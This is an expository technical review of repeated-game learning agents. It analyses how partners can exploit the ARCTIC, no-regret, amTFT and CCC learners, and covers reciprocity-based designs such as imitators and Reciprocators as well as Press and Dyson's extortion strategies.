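These calculations assume that the partner knows, or has learned, how tit-for-tat will respond. *Facing the Grim Truth* reports that a significant proportion of people in experiments always defect, even when the game is likely enough to continue for cooperation to be an equilibrium. They may doubt that their partners would reciprocate. To remove that doubt, the experimenters had people play a robot and told them it would cooperate until they first defected, then defect for good. With payoffs of 1, 0.75, 0.25 and 0, cooperation is a best response to this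 harsher strategy only if γ is at least 1/3, as with tit-for-tat.

### The best reply to risk capital

Now suppose the partner faces ARCTIC with x = 1, the version that cooperates fully whenever its capital is above 0.037. Assume that ARCTIC follows the exact rule, that neither player makes mistakes, that the game has no known last round and that the partner knows the rule. Each exploited round costs ARCTIC 0.25 of capital, and each round of mutual cooperation restores 0.5, up to the cap of 1. One cooperative round therefore makes up for two defections, and the partner can repeat the following three rounds indefinitely:

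| Partner's move | ARCTIC's move | Partner's payoff | ARCTIC's payoff | ARCTIC's capital, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defects | Cooperates | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Defects | Cooperates | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 |

The partner earns 2.75 every three rounds, or about 0.917 a round. ARCTIC earns 0.75 every three rounds, or 0.25 a round, which is its safe value. The partner would earn only 1.25 from the same three moves against tit-for-tat, or about 0.417 a round, because tit-for-tat would defect in the second and third rounds.

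A partner can average at most 0.917 in the long run against a player who averages at least 0.25. Starting from mutual cooperation, each defection adds 0.25 to the partner's payoff and takes 0.75 from the learner's. The partner can therefore lower the learner's average by 0.5 a round, from 0.75 to 0.25, and gain a third of that, which brings its own average to 0.917. ARCTIC's rule allows the partner to reach this limit.

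If ARCTIC starts with no capital, the partner must first cooperate once while ARCTIC defects. Over 100 rounds, including that first one, the exploiting partner earns 90.75 and ARCTIC earns 25.75. If the partner cooperated throughout, it would earn 74.25 and ARCTIC would earn 75.25.

When ARCTIC has full capital, a defection gains the partner 0.25 and does not change ARCTIC's next move. The partner can defect in two of every three rounds without being punished, so, unlike with tit-for-tat, steady cooperation is not the best reply at any discount factor.

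Changing the settings reduces the partner's gain but doesn't remove it. Dividing the gains and losses by 10 would make ARCTIC's safety guarantee consistent, but it keeps their ratio the same, so the partner can still defect twice for each time it cooperates. With x = 0.5, ARCTIC cooperates half the time, losing 0.125 of capital each time the partner defects and gaining 0.625 each time it cooperates. The partner can then defect five times for every cooperation and earn about 0.58 a round, compared with 0.375 for steady cooperation.

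Roman and colleagues trained their networks with x = 0.5. If the networks had followed the rule exactly, an exploiter would have earned about 58 over 100 rounds. None of the partners they tested came near this, and the defector earned 25.56. A constant defector is a poor test of how much a partner can exploit ARCTIC, because it never gives ARCTIC any capital to lose.

Roman and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. They say ARCTIC is protected against adversaries, but "exploitative agents", which try only to maximize their own reward, could hold it below its fair share. They don't say how far below, but under the assumptions above, ARCTIC loses the entire gain from cooperation.

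### Why limiting losses does not deter defection

In a zero-sum game, protecting oneself also deters the other player, because whatever one player secures, the other can't have. An opponent who faces a safe poker strategy therefore has nothing to gain by trying to outwit it. In the prisoner's dilemma, protecting oneself doesn't guarantee deterrence. ARCTIC can secure its 0.25 while its partner earns anything from 0.25 to 0.917, and the partner chooses based on its own payoff.

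To make defection unprofitable, the learner must make the partner lose more afterwards than it gained. With tit-for-tat, a partner that has defected can return to mutual cooperation only by cooperating once while tit-for-tat defects, which earns it 0 in that round. ARCTIC imposes no such loss while it has capital, so the partner can defect, gain 0.25, and go straight back to earning 0.75.

Raising ARCTIC's benchmark would reduce the partner's profit from defecting, but would not eliminate it until the benchmark reached 0.75. If the benchmark were 0.5 a round instead of 0.25, each defection by the partner would reduce ARCTIC's capital by 0.5 and each round of mutual cooperation would restore 0.25. The partner would then have to cooperate in two rounds out of three to keep ARCTIC cooperating, and would earn about 0.833 a round, still more than the 0.75 from steady cooperation. At a benchmark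 of 0.75, mutual cooperation adds nothing to the capital, so ARCTIC can make up a loss only by defecting while its partner cooperates, much as tit-for-tat does.

### Cashing in trust

Roman and colleagues describe ARCTIC's leniency at high capital as learned trust in its partner. A partner can also exploit that leniency by building trust in order to betray it.

Feigning weakness in poker means losing money. Jeary and Turrini's opponent, which played randomly for 100 hands before turning hostile, had to lose in those hands to build up the learner's budget. In the prisoner's dilemma, the partner profits even while building trust, except in the first round, when it cooperates and ARCTIC defects. After that, it earns 0.75 a round while ARCTIC's capital grows, then 1 a round while using that capital up.

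The cap on capital keeps this from getting worse. At full capital, ARCTIC tolerates four defections in a row, which gain the partner one point in total compared with continued cooperation and lose ARCTIC three. Without the cap, 100 rounds of mutual cooperation would build up 50 of capital, enough for 200 unanswered defections. ARCTIC would still count as safe, because it would average exactly 0.25 over the 300 rounds.

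When the last round is known, the partner has an obvious time to exploit ARCTIC. ARCTIC cooperates for the reward it predicts in later rounds, so it needs more capital to justify the risk as those rounds run out. If it recalculates its threshold during the game, with a discount factor of 0.9, it needs capital of about 0.14 with three rounds still to come, 0.19 with two, and 0.37 with one. In the last round no amount is enough, because there are no later rounds in which cooperation could be rewarded.

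Suppose ARCTIC has full capital after round 96 of a 100-round game. The partner can defect in rounds 97, 98 and 99, when ARCTIC's capital is 1, 0.75 and 0.5, which is above the threshold each time. Both then defect in round 100. Over these four rounds the partner earns 3.25, compared with 2.5 if it had cooperated until the last round, and ARCTIC earns 0.25 instead of 2.5.

Tit-for-tat can also be exploited, though less, when its partner knows which round is last. The partner gains by defecting in that round, because no punishment can follow. Defecting one round earlier would gain it 0.25 but lose it 0.75 in the last round, so a sensible partner waits. Hiding the length of the game removes this temptation, but it doesn't stop the three-round cycle against ARCTIC, which doesn't depend on a last round.

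### Playing against a learner whose rule is known

ARCTIC is a special case of a wider problem. A learner that follows a fixed rule is predictable, so another player can choose moves to influence what the learner does next. In *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) call this player the optimizer and ask how much it can earn.

Their learner is a no-regret learner. Over a long game, it earns about as much per round as if it had always played the single best action in hindsight against the same moves by the other player. Deng and colleagues compare the optimizer's earnings with the Stackelberg value, which is the most it could earn by announcing a fixed mix of actions and letting the learner choose its best reply. Under mild assumptions, an optimizer can earn almost this much against any no-regret learner by playing the same mix until the learner has adapted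 to it.

The optimizer can sometimes earn much more against a mean-based learner, which favors whichever action has the highest total payoff so far, as many standard learning algorithms do. Deng and colleagues prove this with a small game. Hartline (2026) works through the game in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* for a learner that always picks the action with the highest total so far. In the version below, each cell gives the optimizer's payoff first and the learner's second.

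| Optimizer's move | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Middle | Learner plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Down | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The Stackelberg value is 0. The optimizer would like to play Down while the learner plays Right, but if the optimizer plays Down more than half the time, the learner's best reply is Middle, and the optimizer loses 2.

Over 1,000 rounds, the optimizer can get around this by playing Up 500 times and then Down 500 times. The learner plays Left throughout the first half, after which the totals it compares are 50 for Left, −500 for Middle and 0 for Right. When the optimizer switches to Down, Left loses a point per round and Middle gains one. After 50 rounds Left has fallen to 0, and the learner moves to Right. Middle would now be the better choice, but its total is −450 and doesn't reach 0 until the game ends. The optimizer earns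 2 in each of the last 450 rounds, an average of 0.9 over the whole game.

The learner ends with a total of 0. It has no regret by the usual standard, since playing Middle or Right throughout would not have earned more. Like ARCTIC, it responds to a running total, so old evidence delays its response to what the other player is doing now.

An optimizer cannot beat the Stackelberg value in the prisoner's dilemma, since doing so requires a learner with at least three actions, as Deng and colleagues show. With these payoffs, cooperating always lowers the learner's payoff by 0.25 in that round. The share of rounds in which a no-regret learner cooperates must therefore approach zero as the game gets longer, leaving its partner with about 0.25 a round. The learner avoids exploitation by giving up the willingness to cooperate that makes ARCTIC exploitable.

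Other work applies the same approach to different learners. *Strategizing against Q-learners* (Arslantas, Yuceel and Sayin, 2024) measures how far an optimizer that knows a Q-learner's algorithm can exploit the learner. The optimizer treats the learner's value estimates as the state of a game and plans its moves in that game. In *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (2026), the optimizer instead relies on advice about the learner's algorithm.

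A partner who knows the learner's rule may still find it hard to work out the best plan. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) proves that in games that are not zero-sum, no efficient method can always come within a small fixed loss per round of the best plan against a mean-based learner, unless P = NP (a conjecture most computer scientists think false). This worst-case result concerns families of games that can grow with the number of rounds. It does not protect ARCTIC, because the partner only has to track one number and the profitable cycle is three moves long.

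Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis find that planning is much easier but less rewarding in zero-sum games. The optimizer can't gain more than the learner's regret, which becomes negligible per round. *No Coin Left Behind* (2026) constructs strategies that extract the most possible, up to a constant factor, from a common family of learners. With a well-chosen learning rate, the optimizer's total gain grows only with the square root of the number of rounds.

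### Defenses and what they cost

The standard defense against an optimizer is to require low swap regret. A learner with low swap regret checks, for each action, whether another action would have done better in the rounds when it played that one. In the example above, the optimizer played Down in every round when the learner played Right. Middle would have earned 1 in each of those rounds, so the learner would soon switch to it. Deng and colleagues prove that an optimizer can't earn more than the Stackelberg value per round against such a learner in a long game.

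Hartline notes that this protection can be slow to take effect. In one of his examples, a learner that gains only 0.01 from choosing correctly could have an average regret of just 0.005 a round and still let the optimizer earn 0.5 a round in a game whose Stackelberg value is 0.

In *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games*, Fikioris, Sivan and Tardos (2026) extend the defense to learners with a limited budget for the whole game, such as advertisers who bid in repeated auctions. These learners can't guarantee low regret against every opponent, because they can't know whether to spend now or save for later. The paper constructs a learner that still keeps the optimizer's payoff close to a Stackelberg value adjusted for budgets. This learner has to randomize, because an optimizer can exploit a deterministic one. In matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other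 wins if they differ, an optimizer who can predict the learner's choices wins every round instead of half of them.

The learner that Fikioris and colleagues study also aims to stay within a fixed spending rate. They point out that letting it spend an accumulated surplus could only raise the value the optimizer can reach. Their budget limits money spent, while ARCTIC's capital limits payoff risked, but the warning applies to any rule that permits future losses because of past gains.

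Low swap regret, however, is the wrong remedy for an agent meant to cooperate. Regret compares the learner's actions with alternatives while holding the other player's moves fixed, so it ignores the main benefit of cooperating, that the partner may cooperate in return. In the prisoner's dilemma, a learner with low swap regret almost always defects. Hartline describes low swap regret as a test regulators could use to check that sellers compete on price. Sellers who keep prices high by playing tit-for-tat with each other would fail it, because each could earn more in any round by undercutting the other.

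*Balancing adaptability and non-exploitability in repeated games* (DiGiovanni and Tewari, 2022) instead judges a learner by its partner's incentives. Its algorithm, LAFF, searches among several strategies, each suited to a different kind of opponent. If LAFF finds evidence of exploitation, it switches to a strategy that enforces a fair division of the payoffs. It is designed to leave the other player no incentive to choose an algorithm that holds LAFF to its fair value or less. ARCTIC's partner has that incentive, since it earns 0.917 a round by exploiting ARCTIC and 0.75 by cooperating.

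## Deep reinforcement learning agents that measure defection and answer it

ARCTIC and tit-for-tat both need a game with two labeled moves, and most environments have no move called "defect". In Coins, a game that Lerer and Peysakhovich designed, two players move around a 5-by-5 board where coins appear in two colors, one belonging to each player. A player earns 1 for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other player's color, the other player loses 2. The only actions are to step up, down, left or right, and a player who steps left could be heading for the other player's coin or taking a detour to their own. An agent therefore has to work out whether its partner is defecting before it can respond.

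### Charging the partner for its gain

Lerer and Peysakhovich first released approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT) in 2017. The agent learns a selfish policy and a cooperative one before it meets any partner. For the selfish policy, two copies of a learner train together, each receiving its own rewards. In Coins, they learn to grab every coin they can reach. For the cooperative policy, two more copies each receive the sum of both players' rewards, and they learn to pick up only coins of their own color. The cooperative training is easier because it amounts to a single learner controlling both players.

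In the actual game, amTFT starts with the cooperative policy. When the partner makes a move that this policy would not have chosen, amTFT simulates the rest of the game many times. Half of the simulations begin with the move the partner made and half with the move the cooperative policy recommends, and in both halves everyone cooperates from then on. The difference in the partner's average reward is an estimate of what it gained:

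$$d = Q_{CC}(s,a) - Q_{CC}(s,a^{C})$$

Here a is the partner's actual move, aᶜ is the recommended move, and Q_CC is the total reward the partner can expect from making a given move in state s if both players cooperate afterward.

amTFT adds these gains to a running debit. Once the debit passes a threshold, the agent switches to the selfish policy for k rounds. It uses further simulations to choose k, so that the partner loses more from the punishment than the debit multiplied by a safety margin. It then clears the debit and goes back to cooperating.

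In the prisoner's dilemma, compared with mutual cooperation, a partner gains 0.25 by defecting against a cooperator and loses 0.5 in each round of mutual defection. With a zero threshold and a margin below 2, one round of punishment is enough. The partner earns 1 and then 0.25, an average of 0.625 per round, compared with 0.75 for cooperating. If the partner discounts later rounds by a factor γ, one round of punishment deters it when γ is above 1/2. Longer punishments can deter less patient partners, down to a γ of 1/3, the same limit as for tit-for-tat.

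Lerer and Peysakhovich prove a general version. If the partner's loss from permanent mutual defection is always large enough compared with the most it could gain from defecting once, even an all-knowing partner does best by cooperating whenever amTFT cooperates. The proof assumes that values are exact and that the selfish policy remains the best reply during a punishment of limited length.

amTFT's debit deters defection because it is measured in the partner's payoff. ARCTIC's capital tracks ARCTIC's own payoff, so a partner can restore it with a round of mutual cooperation. A cooperative move leaves amTFT's debit unchanged, so the partner can't offset its earlier defections by cooperating for a while.

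An agent's own loss can also be a poor guide to how long it should punish a partner. If the partner gains 1 by taking 0.1 from the agent, a punishment that reduces the partner's reward by 0.1 won't discourage it. If the partner gains 0.1 by causing a loss of 1, a punishment scaled to the loss would be ten times larger than necessary, and punishing usually reduces the agent's own reward too.

However, amTFT keeps cooperating with a partner who harms it without gaining anything, because such harm adds nothing to the partner's debit. It also protects itself less well than tit-for-tat does, because it resumes cooperation when a punishment ends, whatever the partner did during it. With one-round punishments, amTFT averages 0.125 against a constant defector in the prisoner's dilemma, half the safe value. It loses another 0.25 each time it returns to cooperation, so its total loss grows without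 limit in an endless game. Lerer and Peysakhovich suggest making each punishment longer than the last.

### Results in Coins and Pong

For Coins, Lerer and Peysakhovich trained 100 sets of agents and ran 1,000 games for each pairing of strategies. They included a stricter agent, Grim, which switches permanently to the selfish policy the first time its partner makes a move the cooperative policy would not have chosen. The table gives the average score of the strategy in each row.

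| Strategy | Against a cooperator | Against a defector | Against amTFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 68 | −56 | 65 |
| Always defect | 109 | 2 | 32 |
| amTFT | 69 | −14 | 63 |
| Grim | 109 | 2 | 33 |

An agent that defects against a pure cooperator raises its score from 68 to 109, while one that defects against amTFT lowers its score from 65 to 32. Two amTFT agents playing each other score 63 points each, achieving most of the gains from cooperation. amTFT is only partly protected against defectors, since it scores 16 points less against one than a defector would.

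Two Grim agents earned only 2 points each, the same as two defectors. Separately trained cooperators don't always make the same moves, and one may take a different route around a coin. Grim treats this detour as defection, while amTFT estimates that the detour gained the partner nothing and continues to cooperate.

The second game was a version of Pong in which a player who scores earns 1 point and the other loses 2. The best joint result is for nobody to score, and the cooperative policies learned to hit the ball gently back and forth. The evidence from this game is weaker. In the paper's summary, a cooperator finishes 2.5 points ahead of a defector when the partner is amTFT, but in its full results both lose 4. In a later comparison by the same researchers, using the same trained agents, the cooperator led by 2.6.

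They also trained a selfish learner against a fixed partner in Coins. It learned to take every coin when the partner always cooperated or always defected, and to cooperate when the partner was amTFT. This is a harder test of amTFT than playing against a constant defector, because the learner could find any weakness to exploit. The same experiment failed in Pong, where training was unstable.

The simulations take a lot of computing power, and replacing them with a learned estimate of Q_CC is difficult. Cooperative policies in Coins never steal, so their training data contain no examples of what a theft earns. Lerer and Peysakhovich got a usable estimate only after adding a stage of training in which one player mixed cooperative, selfish and random moves. Small errors in the estimate also matter more than usual, because they accumulate in the debit each round.

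amTFT also assumes that both players mean the same thing by cooperation, namely maximizing the sum of their rewards. A partner that aims for equal rewards might look like a defector. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) modifies amTFT to accept a set of definitions. The modified agent first checks whether its partner is following a different definition, and so avoids punishing a disagreement as if it were a defection.

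### Judging a partner by results

amTFT needs to know the partner's moves and rewards, which an agent may have no way of observing. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information*, proposed an agent that uses only its own rewards. The agent, CCC for short, has the same two policies as amTFT. It cooperates while its average reward so far is above a cutoff c and defects while it is below:

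$$c=(1-\lambda)\,r_{CC}+\lambda\, r_{CD}$$

r_CC is the agent's average reward when both players cooperate, r_CD its average when it cooperates with a defector, and λ sets how lenient it is, from 0 to 1. In the prisoner's dilemma r_CC is 0.75 and r_CD is 0, so with λ = 0.05 the cutoff is 0.7125.

This is enough when the game is ergodic, which here means that the long-run average reward for any pair of policies doesn't depend on where the game begins. Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that in such games, if the partner always cooperates, both players eventually earn the cooperative average. They also prove that if the partner's behavior keeps CCC's average reward below the cutoff in the long run, the partner earns no more than it would from mutual defection.

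The proof does not rule out a partner that defects occasionally while keeping CCC's payoff just above the cutoff. In the prisoner's dilemma with λ = 0.05, such a partner can defect in almost 5% of rounds and earn about 0.7625 a round, while CCC earns slightly more than 0.7125. The partner gains little compared with the 0.917 it could earn against ARCTIC, because CCC's cutoff is close to the value of full cooperation.

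A long average also changes slowly. After 1,000 rounds of mutual cooperation, a partner could defect 53 times in a row before CCC's average fell below 0.7125. The partner can win back CCC's cooperation by giving it extra reward, which Peysakhovich and Lerer compare to apologizing with flowers. One round is enough to raise the average above the cutoff again if the partner cooperates right after those 53 defections, while CCC defects and earns 1. The longer the partner waits to cooperate, the more such rounds it needs.

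In practice the agent simulates one batch of games between two cooperators and another between a cooperator and a defector. It then sets a cutoff for each time step, a little below the poorer results from the first batch, to allow for ordinary bad luck and for differences between separately trained partners.

Peysakhovich and Lerer tested CCC in a game called Fishery, where two agents fish on opposite sides of a lake and can't see each other. A young fish is worth 1. If an agent leaves it alone, it swims across, matures and is worth 3 to the other agent. Selfishly trained agents took every fish. CCC cooperated with cooperators and soon stopped cooperating with defectors, although it never observed its partner's actions.

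They then compared CCC with amTFT in two versions of Pong. In the ordinary version, an agent loses 2 when it concedes a point. In the risky version, it loses 20 with a probability of 10% and nothing otherwise, so the average loss is the same. A score of 0 in the first row is the best two agents can do together.

| Measure | CCC, ordinary | amTFT, ordinary | CCC, risky | amTFT, risky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
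| Score against a copy of itself | 0 | −1.6 | −0.2 | −3.6 |
| Score against a defector, compared with defecting | −4.6 | −5.2 | −12.2 | −3.1 |
| Partner's advantage from cooperating instead of defecting | 3.3 | 2.6 | −5.7 | 2.5 |

CCC did slightly better than amTFT in ordinary Pong and needed much less computation. In risky Pong, a partner did 5.7 points better by defecting against CCC than by cooperating. Nine times out of ten, CCC lost nothing when a defector scored, so in games of 1,000 time steps it often noticed the exploitation too late. amTFT estimates the partner's gain when the partner acts, and that gain doesn't depend on the other player's luck.

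Luck can also make a cooperative partner look like a defector. Peysakhovich and Lerer give the example of a person who divides money by rolling either a fair die, which usually splits it equally, or an unfair die, which usually doesn't. If the person chooses the fair die and it produces an unequal split, CCC counts that as defection, while amTFT would respond to the choice of die. They add that people in experiments also respond strongly to the outcome, even when they know which die the other person chose.

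In a long enough game such accidents average out, but how long that takes depends on how variable the rewards are and how slowly the game moves between states. A longer game doesn't help if conditions have changed permanently. If a lake had fewer fish than the one the agent trained on, CCC would mistake the poor catch for defection by its partner. For cases where an unknown condition affects both players equally, Peysakhovich and Lerer suggest comparing the two players' rewards, but CCC was designed to work without seeing its partner's rewards.

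### Matching a partner's niceness

Both amTFT and CCC switch between two policies that they learned in advance. *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Eccles, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) instead trains agents that learn to reciprocate during the interaction itself. It calls these agents "imitators" and the selfish learners "innovators". An imitator receives the game's ordinary rewards, minus a penalty when it is either more or less "nice" than the innovator.

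The niceness of an innovator's action is the difference it makes to the imitator's expected future reward:

$$n(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$$

Q is the imitator's expected reward after the innovator takes action a in state s, and V is its expected reward before the innovator acts. Suppose an innovator has a 90% chance of cooperating in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. V is then 0.675, so cooperating has a niceness of 0.075 and defecting has a niceness of −0.675.

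The imitator adds up the niceness of the innovator's past actions, giving older ones less weight, and does the same for its own. The penalty is the squared difference between the two totals. The imitator scores its own actions using the estimates it learned from the innovator's actions, as if the players had traded places. The method therefore works only in games where both players have the same actions and payoffs.

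This measure, like ARCTIC's capital, is about the agent's own payoff. Matching can still deter defection if the partner loses more from being treated the same way than it gained by defecting. In Coins, an agent gains 1 by stealing a coin and loses 2 when one of its own is stolen.

Niceness is defined so that an innovator's actions average zero over its usual behavior. An innovator that always steals scores about zero for each theft, because the imitator already expects it. The imitator scores its own actions on the same scale, so leaving the innovator's coins alone would count as unusually nice. The penalty therefore pushes the imitator to steal as well, which keeps it from being an easy victim.

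In Coins, an innovator paired with an imitator took fewer of its partner's coins than selfish learners did, and the total reward was higher. The learned estimate averaged −0.35 for picking up the imitator's coin and was close to zero for picking up the innovator's own coin. The estimate for a theft was much smaller in magnitude than the 2 points the imitator loses, at least partly because the steps leading up to the theft had already lowered the imitator's expected reward.

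Neither the learned measure nor a hand-written one that counted recent thefts led to the near-perfect cooperation seen with amTFT. Eccles and colleagues gave no numerical comparison because they had rebuilt the game. They think a selfish partner learns faster from amTFT because it switches from one policy to another, which makes the consequences of defection very clear.

Imitators have an advantage in games where amTFT would be hard to apply, such as Cleanup. In this game, five players collect apples that stop growing when a nearby river fills with waste, and cleaning the river earns no reward. The best group result requires some players to clean while others collect apples, so amTFT has no single cooperative policy to compare a player with. Players can also cooperate to different degrees by cleaning more or less often.

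Eccles and colleagues trained one innovator with four imitators in Cleanup, and the group earned far more than five selfish learners did. The innovator regularly went to clean the river, and several imitators joined it. If the innovator stays away, it loses the benefit of its own cleaning and some of its followers' cleaning, so it has a selfish reason to go.

In Harvest, apples regrow faster when other apples are nearby, and a patch that players strip bare never recovers. Selfish learners collected their apples, on average, a tenth of the way through the game. If they had collected at a steady rate, the average would have been halfway through. Groups with imitators also overharvested early in training, but they later learned to hold back and earned more.

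Further tests in Cleanup support the view that reciprocity caused the improvement. Eccles and colleagues trained a separate model to predict players' actions and used it to measure how much one player influenced another. With the hand-written measure of niceness, the innovator's influence on imitators was 0.97, compared with about 0.3 between other players. With the learned measure, the difference was much smaller: 0.35 compared with about 0.2. When they removed the imitators and let copies of the trained innovator keep learning together, the copies soon stopped cleaning.

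Some imitators only copied the innovator's typical actions, without the penalty for differences in niceness. Their groups did no better than selfish ones, because copying the innovator's general habits doesn't reward or punish what it has just done. The niceness penalty alone sometimes solved the problem, and adding some copying made the results more reliable.

### Three responses to the same partner

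The prisoner's dilemma shows how the three agents differ. Suppose the partner cooperates in round 2, but an accident destroys the 0.75 the agent should have received. The partner then defects in rounds 3 and 4 and cooperates from round 5 on, whatever the agent does. amTFT has a zero threshold and punishes for one round. CCC starts by cooperating and uses a fixed cutoff of 0.6. The imitator uses the hand-written measure, a count of recent defections, and matches it as closely as it can.

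| Round | Partner | amTFT | CCC | Imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| 2 | Cooperates, but the benefit is lost | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| 3 | Defects | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates |
| 4 | Defects | Defects | Defects | Defects |
| 5 | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |
| 6 | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates |
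| 7 | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates |
| 8 | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |

amTFT and the imitator ignore the accident, since the partner made the cooperative move. CCC's average falls to 0.375, so it defects in round 3, before the partner has done anything wrong. Even if the partner had cooperated throughout, CCC would have defected in rounds 3 and 4. The moving cutoff that Peysakhovich and Lerer use would make such mistakes rarer.

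The partner's first defection adds 0.25 to amTFT's debit. amTFT defects in round 4, ignores what the partner does during the punishment, and cooperates again in round 5. The partner gains 0.5 from its two defections and loses 0.75 from the punishment, so it ends up 0.25 worse off. The imitator answers two defections with two of its own, so the partner loses 1.5. CCC defects until the partner's cooperation brings its average back above 0.6 at the end of round 7.

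### Later designs

More recent work has mostly tried to remove the advance preparation that amTFT needs. Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024), in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, trained agents called Reciprocators, which earn a bonus for returning good or harm. They took the idea of a running tally from amTFT's debit, but the tally measures how the partner affects the Reciprocator's reward. If gₜ is the effect of the partner's move on the Reciprocator's expected reward, and hₜ the effect of the Reciprocator's move on the partner's, the tally B and the bonus are

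$$B_t=B_{t-1}+g_t-h_t,\qquad \text{bonus}_t=B_{t-1}\,h_t$$

When a partner has harmed the Reciprocator, B is negative, so the Reciprocator earns a bonus for harming the partner in return. Subtracting hₜ moves B back toward zero as the Reciprocator retaliates, which prevents the punishment from going on forever.

Zhou and colleagues tested the agents in a prisoner's dilemma with negative payoffs, where two naive learners scored −1.98 each. When a naive learner played a Reciprocator, it scored −1.06 and the Reciprocator −1.03, which is close to full cooperation. The Reciprocator also nearly matched an agent that had practiced steering other learners over thousands of training runs, scoring −1.06 to that agent's −0.98. In Coins, a naive learner paired with a Reciprocator came to prefer its own coins.

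The cooperation was less stable when the agents learned from sampled games. Like niceness, g and h compare each move with the player's usual behavior. Once a naive learner cooperated predictably, its cooperation no longer counted as a favor, the bonus shrank, and the Reciprocator began to exploit the learner. The learner then defected more often, the tally began changing again, cooperation returned, and the cycle repeated. The imitator's scoring avoids this problem because it compares both players' actions with the same baseline. Zhou and colleagues slow the cycle by updating the baseline only occasionally, and set the weight of the bonus by hand.

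A Reciprocator has to know its partner's rewards. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement by having the agent estimate its partner's interests from its own. The agent learns how the partner tends to respond to each of its moves, then estimates what its own reward would be if the two switched roles. Adding this estimate to its own expected reward produces a cooperative policy, and subtracting it produces a hostile one. The players' rewards may differ in size, but both players must have the same actions and the same kind of incentives.

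The agent switches between these policies much as amTFT does. After each move by the partner, it adds to a tally the value it expected from a cooperative partner minus the value it got. When the tally passes a threshold, the agent plays the hostile policy for a fixed number of steps, then resets the tally to zero. The estimate of the partner's interests cancels out of this difference, so the tally measures only the agent's own loss. The rule doesn't ensure that the partner loses more from the punishment than it gained by defecting, so the designer has to choose a threshold and a punishment length that work for the game.

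With suitable settings, the method worked well in simple games. Morri and colleagues paired their agent with a selfish learner trained by PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. In a prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation yields a combined reward of 6, two PPO learners earned a combined 2, while a PPO learner and the new agent earned 5.99. The result was the same whether the agent had trained beforehand or learned both policies while playing. When the agent lacked its hostile policy, the PPO learner exploited it, earning 3.7 to the agent's 0.7.

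Punishment had less effect in a small two-player version of Cleanup. PPO and its partner earned a combined reward of 14 when the partner was another PPO learner, 16 when it was the agent that switched policies and 18 when it was the one that always cooperated. These averages come from five runs and varied by up to 5 points, so the ranking is uncertain. PPO cleaned somewhat more when its partner could punish it, but the punishment froze PPO for five rounds, during which it couldn't clean. Morri and colleagues conclude that retaliation helps less when the main difficulty is dividing up the work.

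Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, replace retaliation with a transfer of reward. An agent that does at least as well as it expected reports its reward to its neighbors. Each neighbor subtracts that reward from its own recent average and sends back the difference, which both use to adjust the rewards they learn from. Suppose one player in the prisoner's dilemma defects after a long period of mutual cooperation. It reports a reward of 1, and the other player, whose recent average is 0.75, sends back −0.25. The defector's reward falls to 0.75, no more than it would have earned by cooperating, and the other player's rises from 0 to 0.25.

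The neighbor replies with its average reward rather than its latest, so one unlucky round has little effect. In Altmann and colleagues' tests, an earlier incentive method failed when payoffs changed scale. This adjustment scales with the rewards, so designers don't have to reset it. But it only works if all the agents report honestly and learn from the adjusted rewards. amTFT, CCC and the imitators have no such requirements for their partners, so they can be used with a selfish one.

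## Agents that adapt during play and push each other toward cooperation

amTFT punishes defection because its designers programmed the punishment. An agent could instead work out during a game how its partner behaves, then play whatever earns the most against that partner. It would cooperate with tit-for-tat and defect against a constant defector, although nobody had told it to reciprocate. But it would also accept a bad deal from a partner if refusing paid even less. This makes an adaptive agent easy to exploit. When both players have the same weakness, however, the pressure they put on each other can lead them to cooperate.

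### Extortion

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that one player can force an unequal split of the gains from cooperation. An extortionate strategy consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of the previous round. For payoffs of 1, 0.75, 0.25 and 0, their formulas give the following strategy, which claims three times the partner's surplus, where "surplus" means payoff above the safe value of 0.25.

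| Previous round | Extortioner's chance of cooperating | Change from its last move | Its surplus minus 3 × partner's surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 0.8 | −0.2 | −1 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 0.5 | −0.5 | −2.5 |
| Only the partner cooperated | 0.3 | +0.3 | +1.5 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The changes in the third column count cooperation as 1 and defection as 0. Over a long game they must average zero, because the extortioner's rate of cooperation can't rise or fall forever. Every number in the last column is five times the one beside it, so the last column must average zero too. The extortioner's surplus is therefore three times the partner's, whatever the partner does. Press and Dyson proved this by setting a determinant to zero, so they called the wider family zero-determinant strategies.

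If the partner always cooperates, the extortioner cooperates in 60% of rounds. The partner earns 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45 a round and the extortioner earns 0.45 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.85. The partner can't earn more than this against the extortioner, and would earn 0.25 by always defecting. Press and Dyson used the conventional payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, for which the extortioner's four probabilities of cooperating are 11/13, 1/2, 7/26 and 0. A fully cooperative partner then earns 1.91 a round and the extortioner earns 3.73, while mutual cooperation would earn them 3 each.

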